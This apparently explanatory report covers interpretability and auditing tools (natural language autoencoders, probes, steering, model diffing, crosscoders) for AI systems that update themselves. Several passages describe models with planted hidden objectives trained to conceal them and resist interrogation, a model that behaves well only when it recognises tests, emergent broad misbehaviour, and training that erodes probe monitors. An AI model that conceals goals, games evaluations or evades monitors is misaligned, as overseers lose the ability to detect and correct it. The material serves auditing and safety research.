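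Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% with other tools. A sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, so the agent could see one symptom but not what connected it to the others. The NLA mainly helped explain odd behaviours and did not significantly increase the number the agent found.

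This is a real improvement, but more than five in six audits still failed, and the researchers had some advantages an ordinary auditor lacks. They trained the NLA at a layer where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the general idea. The team also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, after finding that the old rules undervalued it. When the agent could search documents from the model's first training stage, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

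#### When the explanations are wrong

NLAs often invent details. When the prompt was the first line of a poem about a carrot, one explanation referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Another named a specific historical source when the text was about Korean historical records in general. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* puts the Opus 4.6 NLA's accuracy at 64% for claims about a text's theme, 28% for claims about people or things in it and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens, so auditors at Anthropic look for repeated themes and don't rely on single statements.

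Operators can check a verbalizer's claims about the prompt by reading the prompt, but they have no such check for its claims about the model's internal processing. The verbalizer may also add its own inferences to what the activation contains.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also tests how much the explanations depend on the initial summaries. It compares two NLAs trained on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, one with normal summaries and the other with deliberately false ones. Judges rated 99.3% of the second NLA's claims implausible, yet its FVE was 0.68, against 0.70 for the first. Even in the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. A good reconstruction score is very weak evidence that an explanation is true. One possible reason is that most of the reconstruction depends on the last paragraph, which identifies the final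 token, and even the false summaries usually quoted that token correctly. The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, and the much higher accuracy for Opus 4.6 suggests that the problem is less severe in larger models.

NLAs require a lot of compute, which limits how widely an operator can use them. Training one for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. An NLA also generates about 500 tokens for every activation it explains, so using it on every token of a conversation is impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. Probes can run on every token, so an operator might use them to choose which passages to explain with an NLA.

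### Testing whether a feature causes the behaviour

A readable feature may have no influence on the network's answer. The hospital network described earlier learned to recognize an emergency ward's label on X-rays. The label and severe disease occur together, so a probe for severe disease might be detecting the label instead. Even a probe that correctly detects the label shows only that the activations contain this information, which the network may not use.

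To find out, a researcher changes the feature and leaves everything else alone. If w is a direction of length one, then

h′ = h − (w · h)w

removes the part of the activation that lies along it. If the network relies on the label, removing this direction should change its diagnoses for X-rays with the label and leave the others mostly unchanged. If nothing changes, the feature was probably only correlated with the behaviour. "Probably" is necessary because networks can contain several copies of the same information, and later layers sometimes compensate for damage to earlier ones.

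A researcher can also push the activation in a chosen direction, which is known as *steering*. (Operators can use it to repair errors too, as a later section explains.) With an NLA, the researcher edits the explanation and passes both versions through the reconstructor. If Δ is the difference between the two results, the changed activation is

h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The explanation at the end of the line suggested that Opus 4.6 was already preparing to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed rabbits to mice, carrots to cheese and "habit" to "house" in the explanation. With enough steering, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The method worked cleanly only about half the time, and the edited text contained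 the word "mouse", so the steering may simply have made that word more likely.

A second experiment avoids this objection. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The explanations mentioned the reward, although the model's answers did not. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than after steering in a random direction, and it always answered with a number. Because the edit did not add the word "odd" or any particular number, the result is better evidence that the feature represented what the model would be rewarded for. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

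Steering can also cause side effects that look like confirmation. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misbehaviour, the rate was 0%. Researchers then subtracted a direction associated with recognizing tests, and the rate rose to about 8%. They concluded that the model had been behaving well because it recognized the tests. The change might instead have damaged the model and made it behave badly for unrelated reasons, but a comparison with random directions of the same strength makes this less likely.

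Some checks don't require changing activations. In one conversation where Opus 4.6 switched to Russian, the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers replaced it with champagne, and the model still answered in Russian, so vodka was not the cause. To investigate the misreported sum, they used an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each feature contributed to an output. The graph showed that features for the model's own answer outweighed those for the tool's result.

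### The disagreement about full explanations

For years, many researchers hoped to explain how every part of a neural network contributes to its behaviour. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up this aim in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they now choose a practical problem, try the simplest method first and measure whether it works.

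One reason was their experience with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 on them and expected a classifier built from a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Results were also poor for unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. In the work on Sonnet 4.5, sparse autoencoders did no better than a steering direction computed from one pair of contrasting prompts. Nanda and colleagues still consider them useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a feature that marks whether a model knows facts about a person. But once researchers know what they are looking for, they usually do better with a labelled dataset.

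Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had moved from a long-term effort to explain networks fully to work that should improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes methods that read activations more urgent. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

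Some researchers think the field is giving up too early. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputes one of the main reasons for pessimism, the theory of *superposition*. According to this theory, a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so nobody can study the neurons directly. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence, and that better tools and newer models give a different picture. Preliminary checks of the model Qwen3-32B treated the positive and negative sides of a neuron, its "poles", as separate units. About 90% of the poles examined had one main function, another 7% had two related ones, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable.

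If these figures hold up, researchers could study a network's own parts instead of an imperfect dictionary. But Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single job. Researchers could also know what most neurons respond to without knowing the rules those neurons implement together. Even if every neuron in the pneumonia network had had a clear label, a doctor would still have needed to work out how the neurons combined to lower the predicted risk for asthmatics.

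A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that demanding results within ten years can exclude the most important work. Another commenter replied that most progress in the world comes from small improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues more specifically that if teams must always beat simple black-box methods, they will keep whatever scores well and drop work that produces understanding. It criticizes NLAs on this ground, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an explanation.

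A probe or an NLA can find a hidden error without a complete account of the network, as in the case of the unexpected Russian. But if these tools find nothing, an error may still lie in something they cannot read. A full explanation would let an operator conclude that a rule is absent, which neither tests nor partial readings allow. Nanda and colleagues agree that such an explanation would be valuable and don't rule it out, but they doubt that it is near. Dictionaries still leave large reconstruction errors, and analysing an agent that takes many steps and uses tools is much harder than analysing a single answer.

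### What updates do to the tools

When a system retrains, the direction that represents a property can rotate, while a probe trained on the old version still measures along the old direction. If the angle between the two directions is θ and nothing else changes, the probe's separation between inputs with and without the property shrinks to cos θ of its original size. That is 87% at 30 degrees, 50% at 60 degrees, and zero at 90 degrees. The probe still produces a score for every input, so an operator gets no sign that it has stopped working.

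A probe can still work after a large update to the model. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and used them unchanged on two later versions of each, one tuned to follow instructions and the other trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the reasoning models, rotation alone would have left 82% to 86% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, but the probes kept 88% to 98%.

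*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found much more damage. The study trained probes for four properties on two open models, applied twelve kinds of update and tested the old probes at six layers, with 2,520 tests in total. Quantization stores the weights with less precision to save memory. LoRA retrains a model with less compute by training only a small set of added weights, and QLoRA does the same on a quantized model.

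| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three families of methods) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1% to 3% of tests | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The property a probe detects also mattered. Over all updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmful requests and 8% for requests a model should refuse. The last group used the same prompts as Tsatsos's main test, which helps explain why the two studies seem to disagree. But good results on those prompts do not hold for every model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that standard probes on a smaller Qwen model lost about 0.08 to 0.10 AUC after training on refusals.

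AUC can understate the harm to a monitor that must keep false alarms rare. Duan found that AUC for harmful requests fell by a median of only 0.024, but the share of these requests the probe caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

The information usually survives the update. Probes that Duan retrained on the new activations recovered most of the lost performance. A less demanding repair, which realigns the activations without any labels, worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. These results come from only two models, but they suggest that operators who retrain their systems should keep a labelled test set, run the probe on it after each update, and realign the activations or retrain the probe if its score has fallen.

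Repeated training can turn a direction much further than a single update can. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained to reduce a probe's score for harmful text. When the researchers refitted the probe after each update, its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees, although a newly fitted probe could still detect the harmful content. This is a severe case because the training acted directly on what the probe measured. An operator who uses a probe's score as a reward in a self-updating system would create the same conditions.

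Dictionaries can also become outdated when a model is updated, though this is harder to notice. Tsatsos cites research in which a sparse autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version, while one for an early Gemma model reconstructed the chat version's activations poorly. In another study of three model families, reconstruction became 7% to 8% worse, and the old features remained relevant but became active in different patterns. A feature's label may therefore be wrong after an update, even if the reconstruction error hardly changes. One response, explained in the next section, is to train a shared dictionary called a crosscoder on both versions.

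Less is known about NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw NLAs transfer well between retrained versions of the same model but did not study this carefully. Since an NLA takes far more compute to train than a probe, an operator whose system retrains every night could not train a new one each time.

Updates to memory or instructions don't change the model's weights, so they don't turn a probe's direction in this way. But they do change the text the model processes, so a probe trained on short customer requests may give misleading scores once fifty stored cases precede each request.

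## Comparing a system before and after an update

When a programmer changes a few lines of a large program, a colleague can use a tool to list the changed lines and review only those. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope of reviewing neural networks in the same way. *Model diffing* means comparing the internals of two versions of a model to find what an update changed.

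Comparison suits self-updating systems because each update produces a new version, f(t+1), that operators can compare with the old one, f(t), if they saved it. Training a probe requires someone to name the error first, but a comparison shows what changed, and people then judge whether each change is an error. The list of changes should be fairly short, since an update usually takes far less computation than the model's original training. But a comparison cannot reveal an error that both versions share, such as the asthma rule in pneumonia models retrained on the same kind of records.

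### Cases that were right and are now wrong

The simplest comparison needs only black-box access. The operator runs both versions on the same cases, for which it knows the correct answers, and counts four kinds of result. Here is an example with 10,000 cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,600 | 400 |
| Old version wrong | 500 | 500 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, so the update looks like a success, but 400 cases got worse. They could all come from the same small group of customers. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these cases *negative flips* and measures them as a share of all cases:

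negative flip rate = (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all cases)

In the example this is 4%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides instead by the number of cases the old version got right, here 9,000, which gives 4.4%, so published rates are not always comparable. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also calculates the share of the new version's errors that are negative flips. In the example, the update caused 400 of the new version's 900 errors, or 44%.

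Real updates can produce similar results. In one test in *MUSCLE* (2024), updating the language model from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy only from 72.74% to 72.91%, yet the negative flip rate was 10.27%. Across the updates in that paper, smaller gains in accuracy came with more negative flips. Operators therefore cannot infer from a nearly unchanged score that the system's behaviour has barely changed.

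Some flips are due to chance. If a model's answers vary from run to run and it is right 90% of the time on every case, comparing it with itself gives a negative flip rate of about 9%. The operator can measure these chance flips by running the old version twice, or avoid them with settings that make the answers reproducible.

Counting flips also requires knowing the correct answers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested whether signals available while a model is answering can predict which cases will flip, and concluded that no signal does so universally.

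### Differences in free text

Many systems write text in response to prompts that have no single correct answer. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated way to compare such text. The old and new versions answer the same prompts, which are grouped by subject. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from one group and proposes a difference, for example that the new version goes off topic. A second model receives this description and some new answers, and tries to identify which version wrote them. The method keeps only descriptions that help the second model do better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested. Proposing and testing one description costs about nine US cents.

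For a test with a known answer, the team gave a model a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. In every run, at least one description matched the persona. On average, the persona showed up in 65% of the prompt groups.

The team then tried the method on ROME, a technique that changes single facts by editing a model's weights. After ten edits to Llama 3 8B, a standard yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change, but in free text the edited model often drifted to the topic of Belarus, Albania or the USSR, apparently because one of the edits concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital. The team could find this drift without suspecting it in advance. The edited model also justified harm or deception more readily.

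The result still depends on the prompts. When Pope and colleagues compared a model before and after it was trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 descriptions from personality prompts passed the test, but about ten of 50 did when the prompts asked for facts about people and things. The method could miss a failure that rarely appears in ordinary answers.

### Reading the difference in activations

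With white-box access, an operator can look for a change without finding a prompt that triggers it. For the same text and the same token, the difference between the two versions' activations is

δ = h_new − h_old

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied models after *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller dataset. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged δ, the difference in activations between the original and fine-tuned models, over 10,000 random web texts. To interpret the average, they inserted it into a prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. They also steered the model with it. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, both methods produced words about cooking, even though the web texts were unrelated to cooking.

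The team tested this on 33 models with planted behaviours. An agent based on GPT-5 had to work out the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. With the activation results and up to five exchanges with the models, it identified the general purpose for 91% of them. An agent without those results but with up to 50 exchanges did so for only 39%. When graded on details, the agent with the activation results scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

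The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can predict the examples better by making cake-related words more likely everywhere. So the 91% is a poor guide to ordinary updates. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of general web text, the agents no longer scored above 2 on average. The broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left few traces or none. An update on a single kind of complaint might therefore leave a trace that is easy to read, but an update on a month of varied requests probably would not.

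A later method works better when the fine-tuning data is mixed with other text, and it doesn't need access to the model's internals. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares only the *logits*, the scores a model gives to every possible next token. At each position in a set of general texts, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after the update, then counts how often each token appears on these lists. About 1,000 texts with 30 positions each are enough. The method found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every mixture tested, up to two parts web text to one part fine-tuning data.

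Kocher and colleagues also tried it on an open model with the same 52 planted biases about reward models that Anthropic's auditors had used. Tokens such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language, pointed to about a third of the biases. But the researchers had a list of the biases to compare the tokens with. An auditor who saw only "Kotlin" would still have to find out what the model did differently with Kotlin code. Some biases, such as one about colour words in Spanish answers, became visible only with other texts.

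### A feature behind broad misbehaviour

An average difference in activations is a single direction, which can combine several changes. A sparse autoencoder can separate that direction into features. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) used one to study why models that learn to misbehave in one narrow task sometimes misbehave more broadly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, with each set containing either bad advice on one subject or insecure code. After training on wrong car maintenance advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

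The team ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 prompts and ranked 2.1 million features by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly caused misbehaviour. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters from its original training texts, and that fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthened this imitation, which affected answers on every subject.

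The researchers also mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. The feature's activation rose substantially with as little as 5% bad data, when the misbehaviour test still gave a score of 0%. Misbehaviour appeared in that test only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Operators whose systems retrain on slightly contaminated data could therefore notice the problem before it shows up in behavioural tests, if they already know which feature to watch.

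Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that caused it, and compared models before and after brief training. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the relevant ones were still among the top 100, but they did not test whether anyone could identify the harmful ones without the prompts. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a refined ranking that cancels out features that shift only because of the subject matter. The researchers still chose by hand from the top 200 features for each subject.

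### One dictionary for both versions

A dictionary trained on one version may have no entry for something that only the other version represents. A *crosscoder* is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns a single dictionary for both. It receives the activations of both versions on the same text, produces one list of feature strengths f, and rebuilds both sets of activations from it:

f = ReLU(W_old h_old + W_new h_new + b)

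ĥ_old = D_old f + b_old and ĥ_new = D_new f + b_new

Feature i has the same strength fᵢ in both versions but a separate direction in each, dᵢ,old and dᵢ,new, which are columns of D_old and D_new. In the original form by Lindsey and colleagues, training minimizes

L = ‖h_old − ĥ_old‖² + ‖h_new − ĥ_new‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢ,old‖ + ‖dᵢ,new‖)

The penalty depends on the length of each direction. If a feature helps rebuild only the new version's activations, training shrinks its direction in the old version to save on the penalty. The ratio

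rᵢ = ‖dᵢ,new‖ / (‖dᵢ,old‖ + ‖dᵢ,new‖)

is therefore close to 1 for features found only in the new version, close to 0 for those found only in the old one, and about 0.5 for shared features.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the versions of Claude 3 Sonnet from before and after fine-tuning. Between 4,000 and 5,000 features were specific to each version. That leaves about 1% of the features to examine, but most of them made no immediate sense. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, later found that such features tend to be active very often and to respond to several unrelated things.

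Many features that a crosscoder assigns to only one version are not exclusive to it. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues trace these false positives to the sparsity penalty. Suppose the penalty weight λ is 0.8 and a feature has strength 1. If the feature's true length in the new version is 1, keeping it there adds a penalty of 0.8, while dropping it adds a reconstruction error of 1² = 1, so training keeps it. If its true length in the old version is 0.3, keeping it there adds a penalty of 0.24, while dropping it adds an error of only 0.3² = 0.09, so training drops it. The feature then looks new, although the old version had a weaker form of it. A feature can also look new because the crosscoder uses other dictionary entries to represent the same concept in the old version.

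To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well a supposedly new feature would explain the old version's activations. They compared the raw and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and most of the 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat version failed this check. They then trained a crosscoder that replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest features, about 100 per token. Most of the exclusive features it found were genuine.

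Even this crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs. A learned error may involve no new feature. For example, a customer-service model that learns to offer refunds to anyone who sounds annoyed probably already had features for refunds and annoyance.

Crosscoders can also miss real changes. A narrow update adds little to the total reconstruction error, so training uses most of the available features for what the versions have in common. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term for the difference itself:

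L_Δ = ‖(h_new − h_old) − (D_new − D_old) z‖²

Here z contains only the strengths of features reserved for differences, which make up 80% of the dictionary. To make the effects of the update more visible in the training data, the team also had each version answer 100,000 random prompts and then ran both versions on all the answers.

They tested the method on ten models with planted behaviours, which had between one and nine billion parameters and came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The planted behaviours included false facts, harmful advice and a secret word. The method found at least one feature that influenced the planted behaviour in all ten models, while the best rival crosscoder did so in six. When the team compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, every reserved feature had a ratio between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked new. This is an easy test because identical copies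 have identical activations, and comparing two versions retrained on different harmless data would be a better one. Plain activation differences revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning about as well as the method did in most cases, and better in one.

An operator may also replace a model with one of a different design. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve some of the dictionary's features for each model, so that these features cannot help rebuild the other model's activations. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B and found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Steering with either feature strongly changed the answers of the model it came from but hardly affected the other model.

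Earlier research had led the researchers to expect political features. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, they found a feature they had not known about, which controls GPT-OSS-20B's refusals on copyright grounds. This is good evidence that a comparison can reveal behaviour nobody has named. But most of the features found in only one model did not match any meaningful difference in behaviour, and the American exceptionalism feature did not appear every time they retrained the crosscoder. They recommend using the method for a first screening, followed by other tests.

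Jiralerspong and Bricken also suggest that model diffing might have caught the flattery in the April 2025 GPT-4o update before its public release. This is a conjecture, as they did not compare those two versions. They report that in preliminary tests their method had difficulty comparing models before and after fine-tuning, which is the kind of comparison the GPT-4o case would have required.

### Memory, instructions and code

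Memory, instructions and code are text, so an ordinary program can list every line that an update added, removed or changed. An operator reading that list could spot a new note that recommends the Haversine formula for travel distances. The list is less useful if the system rewrites its whole prompt each time, because almost every line then counts as changed.

Entries that look harmless separately can also cause problems together. For example, the help desk agent might add "answer in two sentences" to its prompt in March and "first thank the customer, then repeat the question" in May. A reviewer could reasonably approve each instruction, but together they leave no sentence for the answer. Two tools can conflict if one writes dates with the day first and the other reads them with the month first. The refund agent's memory had the same problem, even though every entry in it was true.

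In a more extreme example, Minder et al. and Kassem et al. both examined a model that had learned to prefer cats by training on lists of numbers. Anyone reading the lists would have found nothing about cats. The update changed the model's weights rather than a memory store, but it shows that reading every entry is not enough to rule out an effect that the entries have together.

Checking combinations by hand quickly becomes impractical, since 50 entries form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. The operator can instead run the same requests with and without the new entries, keeping the weights fixed, and compare the answers. Pope and colleagues did this for a changed instruction in their persona test. If the behaviour differs, the operator can remove entries in groups to find the cause. If the full set of entries causes the change but neither half does so alone, the cause is a combination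 of entries.

### Many small updates

Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss slow change. Suppose an operator tests every nightly update on the same 10,000 cases and accepts up to 50 negative flips, which are cases that go from right to wrong. If each update causes 20 negative flips and corrects 20 other cases, every update passes and accuracy stays the same. After 30 nights, the system can fail on as many as 600 cases that the first version got right. Internals can also change slowly. If a feature's direction turns by two degrees a night, a probe fitted to one version loses less than 0.1% of its separation on the next. After 45 nights of turning the same way, the direction is at right angles to where it started.

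The operator therefore also needs a *fixed reference version*, a saved copy that stays unchanged as the system updates. This could be f(0) or the most thoroughly tested version. Comparing f(t+1) with f(t) helps show which update caused a change, while comparing f(t+1) with the reference shows how much change has accumulated. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies a similar idea during training, limiting negative flips relative to a saved version as a model learns to decline questions it cannot answer.

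There is little direct evidence on how well comparisons of internals work after a long series of updates. The closest comes from Minder and colleagues, who compared some of their fine-tuned chat models with the base models from before chat training. The differences included the effects of chat training as well as the planted false facts, yet the agent identified the facts about equally well. But the training that planted the facts was narrow and came last. A hundred small updates on varied data would be more like the mixtures in which the traces faded.

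A crosscoder can cover more than two versions if the operator has enough computing power. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) proposes using crosscoders to follow features through successive snapshots of a model taken during its original training. An operator could similarly train one crosscoder on the reference, previous and newest versions.

A reference version becomes less useful as it ages. Intended changes accumulate, and some correct answers may change too, so the list of differences gets longer and harder to check. The operator can adopt a newer reference after a thorough audit, but any error the audit missed becomes part of the baseline, and later comparisons won't show it. The original reference is therefore worth keeping as well.

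## Auditing a system for errors nobody has named

Comparing two versions of a system cannot reveal an error that both share, so someone has to examine the system itself. In an *audit*, people or programs conduct a structured search for unwanted behaviour without knowing in advance what it is. Auditors can use any of the tools described so far, but they have to work out where to apply them.

### How an audit proceeds

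Suppose an auditor reads a few hundred conversations with the refund agent, notices several refunds that no customer had asked for, and hypothesises that the agent offers refunds to get better ratings. To elicit the behaviour, the auditor writes new requests in which a refund would make no sense, such as questions about assembling a shelf, and varies the customer's mood. The auditor then searches the agent's memory for entries that link refunds with ratings. To test the explanation, the auditor removes those entries and sends the same requests again. If the refunds stop, the entries were probably the cause; otherwise, the auditor needs another hypothesis.

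The steps can come in a different order. In an example from *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, an AI agent that audits other models started with a model's internals, which suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then tested the model and found that it did.

When an audit of an ordinary system finds nothing, nobody knows whether the system is sound or the auditor missed something. Researchers therefore test auditors on planted-behaviour models, which they have trained to have a known hidden fault. They can then measure how often auditors find the fault and learn which tools help.

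### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the first use of the model that puts chocolate in recipes. The researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of 52 invented reward-model biases and held out the other five as a check. The model exploited held-out biases too, and the only link between these behaviours was the claim in its training documents that reward models score them highly. The researchers concluded that the model had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. At first it readily said so when asked, so they also trained it to conceal the reason for its behaviour.

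Four teams who did not know any of this then investigated the model. Their access to the model and its training data varied, and one team received no training data. After the teams had explored freely for a period, the organizers told them about one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its cause and a list of other behaviours with the same cause. All but the team without training data answered correctly.

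The teams chatted with the model and noted oddities, such as chocolate in sushi. They asked it to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also had it continue the opening of a supposedly private note, and it sometimes wrote about avoiding the subject of reward models. The breakthrough was finding the small part of the training data that described the biases. A team could then read the full list in those documents or ask the model what it knew about the subject.

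The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the active features of a sparse autoencoder, and found one that responded to documents about reward-model bias. Anthropic's researchers later found the documents equally well by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence, so the result is weaker evidence than it first seemed that the method can extract knowledge a model is concealing.

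The autoencoder did better when the researchers started from a symptom. Searching the data for text similar to an omelette recipe with chocolate returned more recipes. With the autoencoder, they found that features for reward-model bias were active while the model wrote the recipe, and switching those features on and off confirmed that they were a cause of the chocolate. However, this autoencoder was trained partly on the planted documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI auditors succeeded with an autoencoder trained on such documents but failed with one trained without them.

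The game is therefore better evidence for the value of access to training data than for the value of access to weights, though few real errors come with a set of documents that explain them. The experiment was also small, with four teams and one model, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the differences between teams.

AI agents can repeat this auditing game, but human auditors can't because they know the answer after playing once. The agent in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* won 42% of its attempts using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with a newer agent, the agent did better with data from only the first training stage, which contained the documents, than with data from all stages. When it had data from all stages, it assumed that the fault came from later training and mostly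 searched there. Extra data can therefore make an audit worse if the auditor starts with a wrong assumption about where the error came from.

### The open replication

Outsiders could not study the original model because Anthropic had not released its weights. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a similar model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, that anyone can download (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They used the same invented documents but a simpler second stage. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, a program counted how many biases each answer exploited, and training favoured the answers with the highest counts over those with the lowest. Like the original, this model learned to exploit the five biases that the team had kept out of the second stage.

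A further stage taught the model to resist questioning. An automated interrogator had often got the model to reveal its objective, but after this stage it almost never succeeded, even when the interrogator already knew the objective. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation also stopped working. In the original model, that method had revealed something about reward-model bias in 1.2% of samples, and asking the model to continue a text about "the assistant" had done so in 11.4%.

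The replica's internals still contained a clue. An existing sparse autoencoder, trained without the planted documents, had a feature that was active when the replica acted on planted biases by adding needless decimals, recommending films or encouraging users to vote. It was also active on the documents about the invented study. But in the original Llama model, the feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry, and an auditor who saw only that description could easily have overlooked it. The team ran no auditing game with this model, so nobody knows whether the feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

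### AuditBench

Auditing one model with one elaborate fault provides little evidence about audits in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every answer, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, one gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and one expresses doubts about AI regulation when the user brings up a specific law.

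Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. Half the models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the behaviour had appeared. Many of these models would state their behaviour when questioned, so the team used an automated interrogator to collect these confessions and rewrote them to reveal nothing. Half the models trained on the rewritten answers alone. The other half also trained on the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, which worked better. Combining the behaviours, planting methods and training methods gave 56 models. Before the training against confession, models that had learned from documents confessed in about 51% of tests, and models that had learned from conversations in about 9%. The team reported that the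 stronger method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out the audits. It could always chat with the model and set the model's instructions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if a separate language model judged any of them correct. The agent audited each model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 audits.

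Three of the black-box tools change the form of the prompt. *Prefilling* supplies the first words of the model's answer, *user sampling* has the model write the user's message, and *text completion* drops the chat format and has the model continue plain text. Each also had a scaffolded version, in which another language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and the agent received all the results. The agent could also read reports from Petri, a program that turns short scenarios into long test conversations. The five white-box tools were a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, two kinds of steering, and the *logit lens*, which converts activations from a middle layer into guesses about the next token.

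| What the agent had besides chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
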